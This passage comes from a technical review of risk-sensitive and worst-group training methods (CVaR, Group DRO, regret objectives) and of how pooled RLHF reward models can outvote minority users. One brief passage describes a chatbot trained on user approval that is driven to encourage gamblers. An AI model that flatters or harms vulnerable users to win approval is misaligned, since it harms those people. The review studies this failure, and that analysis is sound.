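Noise may also have contributed. The theory ranks tasks by their expected return, but in these experiments the algorithm ran each task only once per update, so bad luck could put an easy task in the tail. This effect can be large. In the population where everyone shares the bad episodes, the true person CVaR at 10% is 8, but ranking people by a single episode gives −10, by the average of five episodes about 2.4, and by the average of 100 episodes still only 6.9. RoML is probably less sensitive to this noise because it fits a smooth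 distribution to many low-return tasks instead of training only on the ones that happened to score lowest.

Greenberg and colleagues also tested CeSoR, the episode-CVaR algorithm from *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). On the cheetah tasks with varying mass, it scored 902 on the worst 5%, lower than training for the average did. But CeSoR is not a meta-learning method, so this result doesn't show how much of the gap came from ranking episodes.

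RoML requires control over which tasks come up in training. A developer with a simulator can generate more patients with low insulin sensitivity, but one who trains on real users can't request more people with a hidden trait. RoML also requires the developer to know the task distribution and assume a shape for the adjusted one. If that shape has a single peak, RoML can't concentrate training on both ends of a range at once, such as patients with very low and very high insulin sensitivity.

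### Newer methods for finding hard cases

RoML has to run the controller on a task to find out how hard it is. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) trains a separate model to predict difficulty, so it can screen many candidate tasks without running them. On cheetah tasks with varying mass, this method beat average training by more than 9% on the worst 5%, and its mean was about 10% higher than RoML's.

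Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Robust*, found that training could collapse when a method that concentrates on hard tasks chose from a larger pool of candidates. Its choices clustered around one narrow kind of hard task, so the controller got too little training on the others. They prove that this clustering becomes almost certain as the pool grows, at least when difficulty has a single peak. Their own method favors variety as well as difficulty when choosing tasks. On the worst 5% of cheetah tasks with varying bodies, it scored 993, compared with 855 for RoML and 847 for average training.

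Difficulty also changes as the controller learns, so a ranking can be out of date by the next update. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, therefore predict how hard each task will be after the update. They compared several methods on five sets of robot control tasks. The table shows the average return on the worst 10% of tasks (CVaR_0.9), where higher is better.

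| Tasks | Average training | Plain CVaR training | Wen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, varying speed | −209.9 | −195.5 | −180.2 |
| Walker, varying speed | −34.2 | −26.0 | −1.5 |
| Reaching, varying target | −31.1 | −26.5 | −27.8 |
| Robot arm | 70.1 | 72.9 | 78.3 |
| Lunar lander | 185.5 | 96.8 | 265.8 |

Plain CVaR training helped a little in four tests but nearly halved the result for the lunar lander. The lander results varied widely between runs, so the exact size of that loss is uncertain, but training on CVaR does not guarantee a better CVaR. Qu and colleagues also report poor lander results for plain CVaR training and suspect that it explores too few tasks.

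*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the complementary approach of using test runs to certify how well a finished controller performs across tasks, without changing how it is trained.

All these results come from simulated robots and similar test problems. They show that CVaR training can improve the worst cases when tasks differ in measurable ways, but they don't show how many patients or chatbot users it would protect from harm.

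### CVaR as the worst mix of patients

CVaR also equals the lowest average that an adversary could produce by changing the weights on outcomes within set limits. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this equivalence for episodes. For people, it becomes

CVaR_α = minimum over w of Σ_c p_c w_c J(π; c), with 0 ≤ w_c ≤ 1/α and Σ_c p_c w_c = 1

where p_c is the share of type c in the population and w_c is the factor by which the adversary multiplies it. With α at 10%, the adversary can make any type up to ten times as common. The worst mix for controller B is 80% sensitive patients and 20% rare ones, which gives a mean of 1.2, the same as its CVaR.

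CVaR therefore gives some protection against training on the wrong population. If a clinic sees the same types in different proportions, and no type is more than ten times as common as in training, B's mean there will be at least 1.2. This guarantee covers the clinic's mean but not each patient, and it assumes that every type responds as it did in training. Xie and colleagues' adversary instead changed how the disease behaved and kept the mix of patients the same.

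The limit on the weights also limits how much the objective can protect a rare type. When α is 10%, a type that makes up 0.1% of the population can make up at most 1% of the worst mix.

### Variance, quantiles and full distributions

An older approach subtracts a penalty for variance from the mean, which also penalizes unusually good outcomes. Suppose a new version of controller C raises the two rare patients from +1 to +50 and changes nothing for anyone else. With a penalty of 0.1 times the variance between patients, C's score falls from 2.76 to −0.61. Tamar and colleagues add that such objectives are known to underestimate the risk of rare catastrophes.

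Another option is to maximize a quantile, such as the score of the tenth-worst patient out of 100. In the example, this selects B, with a score of +4, and would still select B if the rare patients' scores fell from −10 to −1,000. Any such drop would lower B's CVaR at 10%. Quantiles can still help with training. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) uses them to improve CVaR learning.

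Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of returns instead of only the mean. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) estimates this distribution, then uses it to improve CVaR. The distribution is usually over episodes, so it cannot show whether the same people always get the lowest returns.

Some methods apply CVaR at every step instead of once to the total return. Mead and colleagues warn that this can make a controller far too cautious or too optimistic. In *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025), one such method did poorly when trained on existing data from an HIV treatment simulator, possibly because its risk-averse policy avoided better states.

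### Patients whom no controller can help

The people with the worst outcomes are not always the people a controller harms. Greenberg and colleagues make this point about objectives that consider only the worst case, since some medical treatments cannot prevent every death. CVaR has the same weakness if enough people have bad outcomes that no controller can prevent. If the worst 10 of 100 patients scored −50 under every controller, CVaR over the worst 10% would be −50 for every controller, and a developer could not use it to choose between them.

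When an objective measures results relative to standard care, a patient whom nothing helps scores about 0 and stays out of the tail of any controller that harms enough others. The hundred-patient example uses such scores, but many objectives use raw outcomes. Outside a simulator, a developer can only estimate scores relative to standard care.

A risk-sensitive objective based on raw outcomes can overlook the people a treatment harms, as the simulated prostate cancer patients show. CVaR based on months without progression would probably give much of its weight to patients with many resistant cells, who also do badly under standard care. But AT50 mostly harmed patients with few resistant cells. A patient whose time without progression falls from 40 months to 20 has lost a great deal but may still not be among the worst outcomes that CVaR averages.

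### Few cases and missing types

A smaller α protects smaller groups but leaves less data to learn from. With α at 2%, a virtual population of 100 provides only two patients. Greenberg and colleagues note that sampling variance grows in proportion to 1/α, so at that level a developer needs about 50 times as much data to match the precision of the ordinary mean.

Sampling bad cases more often in a simulator can reduce this problem. Tamar and colleagues trained a controller for the game Tetris with α at 1% and 200 episodes per update, which left about two episodes in the tail. When they made bad game states more likely and corrected for this in the calculation, training converged more than twice as fast. The same technique could produce difficult episodes more often for a simulated patient, but only from traits and events that the simulator includes.

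Choosing α also requires guessing the size of the smallest vulnerable group. In the example, α has to be below 9.3% to protect a group that makes up 2% of patients. If the rare patients' loss were milder, α would have to be even lower. A later section discusses how much average benefit to give up for this protection.

No value of α protects a type that is missing from training. In the earlier case where developers left out the two rare patients, CVaR never selects C, however small α is. Xie and colleagues prove that a controller trained on the average does nearly as well on new patients if it has trained on enough simulated patients, but only if the new patients come from the same population.

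Risk-sensitive training sometimes helps just outside the training range. Qu and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander on engine strengths from 4 to 20, then tested it on strengths from 1 to 4 and from 20 to 23. Their method performed worse there than inside the training range, but its performance dropped less than that of the other methods. A patient with a trait missing from a patient simulator could differ from the training patients much more than the test landers differed from the training landers.

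CVaR also cannot correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. The chatbot trained on approval has an even stronger incentive to encourage the two gamblers under CVaR than under the average, because they are the least satisfied users when it advises them to stop.

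## Does training for the worst-off group protect it?

CVaR needs no labels, but developers have to guess how small the most vulnerable group is. If they already know who is at risk, they can name the groups and train for whichever one does worst. This worst-group objective is

minimize over θ the maximum over g of E[ loss(θ) | g ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters and g for a group. For a controller, it means maximizing the lowest group average return. Group size does not appear in the formula, so 2 patients can count as much as 90. The same objective can be applied to people's preferences between chatbot answers, which the next section covers.

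### The grouping decides the outcome

The table shows the lowest group average for each of five ways of grouping the hundred patients. In the row for sex, 50 of the patients are women, including all ten sensitive and rare patients.

| Groups | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, sensitive, rare | −40 | −10 | 1 | C |
| Typical, sensitive and rare together | −12 | 1.2 | 1.0 | B |
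| Typical and rare together, sensitive | −5 | 4 | 1 | B |
| Women, men | 5.60 | 5.84 | 2.60 | B |
| Groups with the same mix of types | 7.80 | 6.42 | 2.80 | A |

When each of the three types is its own group, the objective selects C, which harms nobody. If the developers merge the sensitive and rare patients into one "vulnerable" group, the sensitive patients' gains offset the rare patients' losses, and the objective selects B by 0.2 points. Training for the worse-off sex also selects B, which raises the women's average slightly but harms two of them. If every group has the same mix of types, the objective is the same as the ordinary average and selects A.

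The objective also doesn't depend on how well the other groups do, as long as they stay above the worst one. A version of C that gave typical patients +1 instead of +3 would score the same. This is a form of leveling down, which a later section discusses.

### How Group DRO works

Group DRO became the standard algorithm for this objective through the work of Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It starts with a weight q for each group and repeats four steps:

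1. Pick a group g at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on this example, in proportion to the group's new weight.

Suppose a developer trains controller A on the hundred patients. The three types start with equal weights, the loss is the negative of the score, and the step size is 0.02. After one update for each type, the rare patients' weight rises from 33% to 54%. If the controller hasn't improved by then, a second round raises it to 72%. Under the average objective, their weight would stay at 2%.

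An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. The gradual version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. It needs group labels during training but not afterwards, because the finished model applies the same rule to everyone.

Choosing fixed group weights in advance can give the same result as training for the worst-off group when the model is simple and its loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but not always otherwise. Suppose one setting gives two groups losses of 0 and 1, another gives them 1 and 0, and a compromise gives both 0.6. The worst-group objective selects the compromise. No fixed weights would select it, because for any weights that sum to 1, one of the other settings has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar counterexample.

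### Large gains on images and text

Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on three tasks where a shortcut works for most examples but fails for a minority. In Waterbirds, the model tells waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, the model predicts hair color, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

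At first, Group DRO did little. Large networks can memorize their training data, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, so the algorithm has no worst group to prioritize. The failures appear only on new examples. For blond men in CelebA, accuracy was 41.1% with both standard training and Group DRO. On MultiNLI, the worst group's accuracy was 65.7% with standard training and 66.4% with Group DRO. It did rise on Waterbirds, from 60.0% to 76.9%, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the overall result as no improvement.

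They then kept the networks from memorizing, either by stopping training early or by penalizing large parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times more strongly than usual. The table shows the worst group's accuracy on new examples after they tuned these settings for each method.

| Task | Standard training | Equal weight for each group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
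| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points over standard training and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the two image tasks, giving each group equal weight achieved most of the gain. Preventing memorization did not help by itself. With the strong penalty, standard training's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%, because a model that cannot fit all the data loses accuracy on the smallest group first.

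Small groups remained easier to overfit. In one Waterbirds model trained with Group DRO, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,498, so training gives the small group more weight. The worst group's accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while the average fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4, the correction was too strong and hurt performance on the larger groups.

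These tasks suit the method unusually well. A model that classifies images by the bird instead of the background can be accurate for every group, so improving accuracy for one group hardly reduces it for the others. But if a controller cannot tell apart patients who need different doses, improving one group's dose worsens another's, and protecting the worst-off group could harm the others much more.

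### Little gain on hospital records

Results on hospital records were much less encouraging. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models for five prediction tasks, such as whether a patient would die in the hospital. The largest dataset covered 212,140 patients at Stanford, and two others covered intensive care. They grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. They compared standard training on everyone with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, selecting the model with the best worst-group result, and five versions of Group DRO.

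With few exceptions, no other method beat standard training for the worst group or any other. The exceptions were mostly small improvements in calibration, which measures how well predicted risks match actual rates. Balanced sampling improved calibration for Black patients in the Stanford mortality task, and Group DRO improved it for patients aged 75 to 89. When Pfohl and colleagues grouped patients by age, Group DRO made predictions worse for several groups, especially younger patients. The simpler alternatives typically did better than Group DRO.

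A likely reason these results differ from Sagawa and colleagues' is that the groups did not need very different models, so reweighting mainly added noise. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving results for a group may require more patients from it or better measurements, which would add data or information that a new objective does not.

Most of the datasets in their study were large, so the methods might help more with small ones or with extreme imbalance. Some groups were also so small that the study could have missed real differences.

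### When the worst group is only the hardest to predict

A high loss on a group does not always mean that a model serves it poorly. In the Stanford data, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in the hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. Suppose a model predicted exactly its group's death rate for each patient. Its average cross-entropy loss would be about 0.037 for the younger group and 0.170 for the older one. Group DRO would shift weight to the older patients even though the model was equally well calibrated for both groups.

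Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting this unavoidable part from each group's loss. When the groups were defined by age, that version did the least damage of the five, but it did not generally perform better than standard training.

The problem is worse when no controller can help a group much. Suppose one group scores −50 under controllers A and B and −49.9 under C, while typical patients score +10 under A, +7 under B and +3 under C. The worst-group objective selects C, so typical patients each lose 7 points compared with A while the other group gains 0.1. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) instead minimizes the largest regret, where a group's regret is the gap between its result and the best result possible for that group. The largest regret is 0.1 for A, 3 for B and 7 for C, so this objective selects A.

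Regret does not measure harm, though. Among the original hundred patients, the largest regrets are 41 for A, 11 for B and 7 for C, so minimizing the largest regret selects C. If A gave typical patients +15 instead of +10, C's largest regret would rise to 12, and minimizing the largest regret would select B. The rare patients would then be harmed because typical patients could have gained more under A, which is not selected in either case.

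We can also limit how badly the worst-off group may do, then maximize the average within that limit. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) takes this approach and allows a random choice between models. If no type may average less than standard care, the best mix of the three controllers uses B in one episode out of 11 and C in the rest. The mean is then 3.13 instead of C's 2.80, and the rare patients average exactly 0. But this makes sense only if each patient has many episodes. If patients undergo the treatment only once, a rare patient has a 1 in 11 chance of harm.

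### Which problems the methods solve

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, training more than 10,000 models. They separated four problems that can make a group do badly:

- The model learns a shortcut that fails for the group.
- One of the outcomes to predict is rare.
- People with some attribute are scarce in the training data.
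- People with some attribute are missing from it.

The methods consistently helped with shortcuts and rare outcomes. They helped little when people with an attribute were scarce, and not at all when such people were missing. For example, retraining only a network's final layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for shortcuts and 11.9 for rare outcomes. The change was 0.0 points for scarce attributes and −0.4 for missing ones. The rare patients in the hundred-patient example resemble the scarce case, where the evidence for these methods is weak.

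The main comparison assumed that developers had no group labels, so Group DRO could only balance the outcomes, such as sick and healthy. Even so, its worst-group accuracy averaged 64.5% over the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for standard training. One set of chest X-rays, CheXpert, accounted for 60% of that gain, with worst-group accuracy rising from 41.7% to 74.7%. Group DRO did worse than standard training on five datasets. A CVaR method averaged 57.8% over all 12. Group DRO did much better when Yang and colleagues gave it the true group labels.

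Group labels also matter for choosing the final model. When Yang and colleagues stopped training based on overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy was on average 15 points below the best that the same training run could have reached. Using accuracy on the worst-predicted outcome instead, which requires no group labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points. Many methods advertised as label-free still depend on group labels at this stage. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for instance, used group information to choose the final version of every method it compared.

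Higher worst-group accuracy can also come with more false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that, on several datasets, models with better worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision (precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct). A hospital that chose a model by worst-group accuracy alone might send many healthy people for further tests.

### The groups to train on may not be the groups to protect

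If a model works worse for women, training it for the worse-off sex can fail to help. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using the example of a chest X-ray model that diagnosed disease better in one sex. Rebalancing the training data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model treated chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these appeared at different rates in men and women. Once researchers balanced the test images for drains and wires, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

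Alloula and colleagues reproduced this situation in four datasets. In one, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs, and a pacemaker served as the shortcut. The shortcut gave the right answer for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other in training, but was no better than chance in the final test. They trained models with different groupings and measured accuracy for the group they wanted to protect. The table averages the results of Group DRO and balanced sampling.

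| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-off group | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The two groups to protect | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Shortcut and correct answer | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Shortcut, correct answer and group to protect | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

In the second row, the model keeps using the shortcut because it still works for between 80% and 95% of the training data, no matter how a developer weights the two sexes. Weighting by both the shortcut and the correct answer can reduce that share to 50%, which makes the shortcut useless.

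The small drop in the second row is within the variation between training runs. But across four training methods and four datasets, using the groups to be protected as the training groups gave worse overall results than standard training in 10 of 16 experiments. Alloula and colleagues conclude that developers who don't know what causes a gap may do better with standard training. Imperfect labels were less of a problem. Group DRO and balanced sampling worked less well when more than 10% of the labels for shortcut and answer were wrong, but they still beat standard training.

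Alloula and colleagues built the shortcut into their data, so they knew what to group by. Real developers often don't know this, and may have no record of which images show a pacemaker. The experiments also cover only shortcuts. In the hundred-patient example, patients do badly because their bodies respond differently, so the patient types are both the cause of the harm and the groups to protect.

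### Newer methods with fewer or weaker labels

Recent methods have reduced the need for exact group labels. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts models pretrained on many tables of data. On five benchmarks, its worst-group accuracy averaged 72.6% with groups it estimated and 73.7% with the true groups, compared with 71.8% for Group DRO with the true groups. However, estimating groups adds another model that can be wrong and, as *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) notes, also needs tuning.

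Ignoring groups can be worse. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), a method that guarded against bad cases without using groups sometimes did worse than standard training, with accuracy near zero for the worst group. Group DRO partly avoided this failure.

Group DRO also assumes that a group's members will be like those in the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested what happens when the minority group itself changes, for example when the waterbirds on land are a different mix of species. Most of the methods it compared lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy. A clinic could face the same problem if its few patients over 80 were much frailer than the few in the training data.

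Some useful group labels are already in the data, such as which tests doctors ordered. Siddappa and colleagues' updated alert model missed more of the admitted patients who had no laboratory results. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies Group DRO to groups defined by the tests ordered. A hospital always has this information, so the model can also use it when making a prediction.

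### Treatment decisions over time

All the results so far concern single predictions, but a treatment controller makes a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the patient's later condition. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) extend the worst-group idea to such sequences in *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Their groups are sources of data, such as hospitals, and their method, GR-PEVI, learns one treatment policy for all of them from existing records.

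The method works backward from the last decision. At each stage, it fits a separate model for every source that predicts the current reward plus the value of what follows. It then scores each possible treatment a for a patient in state s:

score(s, a) = Σ_i φ_i(s, a) · min_k v_i^k − penalty(s, a)

Here φ_i is a feature of the patient and treatment, and v_i^k is that feature's estimated value in source k. The minimum takes the most pessimistic source for each feature. The penalty is larger where any source has little data. The policy chooses the treatment with the highest score.

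GR-PEVI takes the minimum separately for each feature, which makes the calculation manageable but can give a patient a lower score than they would have in any real hospital. Suppose two features are worth 10 and 2 in one hospital, and 2 and 10 in another. A patient with half of each would score 6 in both hospitals, but GR-PEVI uses the lower value of 2 for each feature and so assigns a score of 2 before the penalty.

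Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy falls short of the best possible worst-case result by at most a constant times

d² H² √( log(2dKHN_max / ξ) / N_min )

where d is the number of features, H the number of decisions, K the number of sources and ξ the allowed chance of failure. N_max and N_min are the numbers of patients in the largest and smallest sources. To halve the bound, the smallest source needs about four times as many patients, and extra patients elsewhere don't help. Pooling similar sources increases the effective size of the smallest one, but adds an error that depends on how much the pooled sources differ.

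The proof assumes that all sources record the same features and that rewards and changes in health depend on them linearly. It also assumes that every source has enough data on the situations and treatments that the best policy would encounter. The penalty matters because records often contain few examples of some treatments. In one simulation, a treatment worked well in three sources and badly in the fourth, but each source had only ten examples of it. Without the penalty, GR-PEVI chose this treatment too often, however much data it had on the others. With a large enough penalty, the error fell at about the rate in the formula.

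Xu and colleagues then applied the method to records of 5,700 people with multiple sclerosis. They divided patients at Mass General Brigham into a younger and an older half and treated the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center as a third source. Every six months for two years, the policy chose between no drug, a standard drug and a high-efficacy drug. The reward was higher when patients reported less disability. The table shows the estimated change in total reward compared with the care patients received.

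| Method | Mass General Brigham, younger | Mass General Brigham, older | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR-PEVI | +3.0% | +2.0% | +3.8% |
| Averaging the sources' models | −1.1% | +2.7% | +3.1% |
| Pooling all the records | −3.1% | −3.3% | −3.4% |

The averaging method did better for older patients but was worse than actual care for younger ones, the pattern that a worst-group objective should prevent. In the worst source, however, GR-PEVI beat averaging by only 0.05 points of total reward, which corresponds to about 0.1 points on the 0-to-8 disability scale. GR-PEVI had the best worst-source result in 30 of 50 random splits of the data.

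No patient received treatment under any of these policies. Xu and colleagues estimated the results from records of other treatment decisions, and they warn that their steps to stabilize the estimates can introduce bias. The proof also establishes little about the size of the error. With 234 features and four decisions, d²H² is about 876,000, while the total reward cannot exceed 4. Unless the unknown constant is tiny, the bound shows only how the error changes with more data.

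The result also applies to each source's average, not to individual patients. If each hospital had a few patients with a rare physiology, the policy could harm all of those patients and still improve every hospital's average.

### Limiting how far the groups can shift

Moving all the weight to one group may be too cautious if that group will never make up the whole population. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, considers a single decision about whether to treat someone and limits how far the groups' shares can change:

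maximize over π the minimum over p of Σ_g p_g A_g(π), with D(p, p⁰) ≤ ρ

A_g is the policy's benefit in group g, p⁰ contains the groups' shares in the data, and D measures how far the new shares p are from p⁰. With ρ = 0, the objective is the ordinary average. As ρ grows, it approaches the worst-group objective.

The limit can leave rare patients unprotected even when they have their own label. With the tenfold limit from the earlier CVaR example, B's worst mix scores 1.2 and C's scores 1.0, so the objective selects B.

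To estimate how each person would have fared under the other decision, Mandal's method uses two models for each group, one of outcomes and one of how likely each person was to receive treatment. It combines them so that errors in one matter less if the other is accurate. The resulting error bound includes a term proportional to

Σ_g p_g / n_g^(β_g + γ_g)

for the least favorable allowed shares. Here n_g is the number of people in group g, and β_g and γ_g describe how quickly the two models improve with more data. If β_g + γ_g is one half, a group of 100 contributes 0.1 times its share and a group of 10,000 contributes 0.01 times its share. When the models improve equally fast in every group, small groups dominate this term, so Mandal recommends collecting more data from them or improving their models.

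This theorem assumes that developers know the groups and that only the groups' shares of the population change, while treatment effects within each group stay the same. It also assumes that the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Mandal tested only a version without groups, using simulated data modeled on a California job-training program. In that experiment, a CVaR policy did significantly better than standard training in Alameda and Butte, two of the three new counties.

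### Smaller groups, less data

Because the objective averages within groups, developers might want to define many small groups, but each would have little data. Pfohl and colleagues' Stanford dataset includes 8,189 Black patients, of whom about 163 died in the hospital. Dividing these patients by the study's six age bands and two sexes leaves an average of about 14 deaths per group, too few to learn much from.

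With many small groups, one may look worst only by chance. Suppose a treatment's expected benefit is 5 points for every patient, and individual results have a standard deviation of 20 points. If a developer randomly divides 1,000 patients into 50 groups of 20, the lowest group average will typically be about −5. Group DRO would then put extra weight on that group even though the treatment works as well for it as for the others. In the next sample, a different group would have the lowest average.

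Some types of people cannot be made into a training group because no record identifies them. Hospitals record age and sex, but rarely how strongly a patient responds to insulin, and a chatbot company has no list of users who are easily swayed by flattery. Worst-group training gives these people no specific protection until someone finds a way to identify them.

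## How can one language model serve users with conflicting preferences?

Chatbot users' choices between answers reveal some of the differences that no record shows. Developers usually pool everyone's choices, which hides these differences again. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to the choices by assuming that

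P(a person picks a over b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) )

where r is an answer's score and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and fitting it means finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Finally, developers train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

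### How a mild majority outvotes a strong need

The formula gives each answer one score, so it treats disagreement between people as noise around a shared opinion. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its users choose between answers with and without information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the US pay for college.

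Suppose 80% of the users have high incomes and lose 1 point when an answer mentions the grant, because it wastes their time. The other 20% are low-income students, who gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant raises the mean by 3.2 points, so maximizing the average would favor it. But if everyone picks the answer that suits them, 80% of the choices favor leaving it out. The fitted score for leaving it out is then higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, and the chatbot learns not to mention the grant. The scores would be the same if low-income students gained 2,000 points, because each choice counts once, regardless of how much the user gains or loses.

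Real people choose less consistently when they hardly care, so their choices partly reflect how strong their preferences are. If each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a high-income user with 1 point at stake chooses to leave the information out 73% of the time, while low-income users almost always choose to include it. Even so, 58% of all choices favor leaving it out. Most choices would favor including it only if high-income users had less than about half a point at stake.

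### Reward models as voting rules

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. This rule differs from both majority rule and ranking by average benefit.

Suppose 60 of 100 users like short answers best, then medium ones, then long ones. The other 40 like medium best, then long, then short. The short answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The medium answer wins only 40% against the short one but 100% against the long one, so its average is 70% and it ranks first under Borda count, which orders options by average win rate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda count, because an option that beats every other head-to-head can still lose. Here the failure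 helps the minority, who like the short answer least.

The outcome also depends on which answers developers include. Without the long answer, the short one would win by 60 to 40. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 users falsely ranked the medium answer last, its average would fall to 40% and their favorite would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method, however it fits the scores, can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons that don't show who made them. The standard method does recover it when people disagree about every answer to the same degree and in the same way. That condition doesn't hold for the Pell Grant, which matters far more to some students than to others.

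*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much training on pooled comparisons can reduce average benefit. It defines distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the trained model delivers. Benefits range from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people pick the answer that benefits them more. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β / 2. With β at 10, the trained model might deliver only a fifth of the achievable benefit.

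An alternative called Nash learning reaches this limit. It seeks a model whose answers would not lose a vote against any rival model's answers. The worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad, and the usual penalty for drifting from the original model can make it exponentially worse as β grows. These worst-case results concern the average across users. Nash learning would also drop the Pell Grant information, because most users vote against it.

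Developers can at least detect hidden disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a spread of scores rather than a single score. Some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the training data didn't show which. One such model attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden differences, compared with 11% for helpfulness data alone and 23% for harmlessness data alone. Ranking answers by the low end of their spread also made the best of these models safer. It preferred the harmful answer for 13.4% of prompts designed to elicit one, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model, and was only 2 percentage points less accurate than that model at judging helpfulness.

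### How much does pooling hurt?

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a single reward model predicts the choices of raters with conflicting preferences. Of 60 simulated raters, 20 wanted concise answers, 20 detailed ones, and 20 technical, formal ones. They made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts and followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. The reward model predicted only 46.9% of the choices of raters it had not trained on, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

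Gopinadh and colleagues then clustered the raters by the answers they preferred and fitted a separate reward model for each cluster. Overall accuracy rose to 67.9%. The group that the single model had served best gained 7.3 percentage points, while the others gained 27.6 and 32.8. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups narrowed from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

Gopinadh and colleagues call the group that the single model served best the majority, but all three groups were the same size, so group size does not explain its advantage. The test covered only about 15 raters and 240 comparisons, so the narrower gap could be due to chance, though the two large gains are hard to explain that way. The reward models were simple logistic regressions, and the researchers did not use them to train a chatbot.

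Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of group size in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They used GPT-4 to simulate users from two groups with different preferences, then fitted a single reward model to the pooled choices. The table shows how often the model predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Ratio of group sizes | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
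| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage had already occurred when the majority outnumbered the minority 2:1, so a group can be a third of the population and still have almost no influence on the reward model.

Evidence from real people is thinner. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts into two clusters. Separate reward models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for a single model. All three were barely better than chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about clustering. The labelers' preferences may also have differed little. In the same dataset, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, found that each of the five most active labelers agreed with the majority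 81% to 87% of the time.

### A reward model for each group

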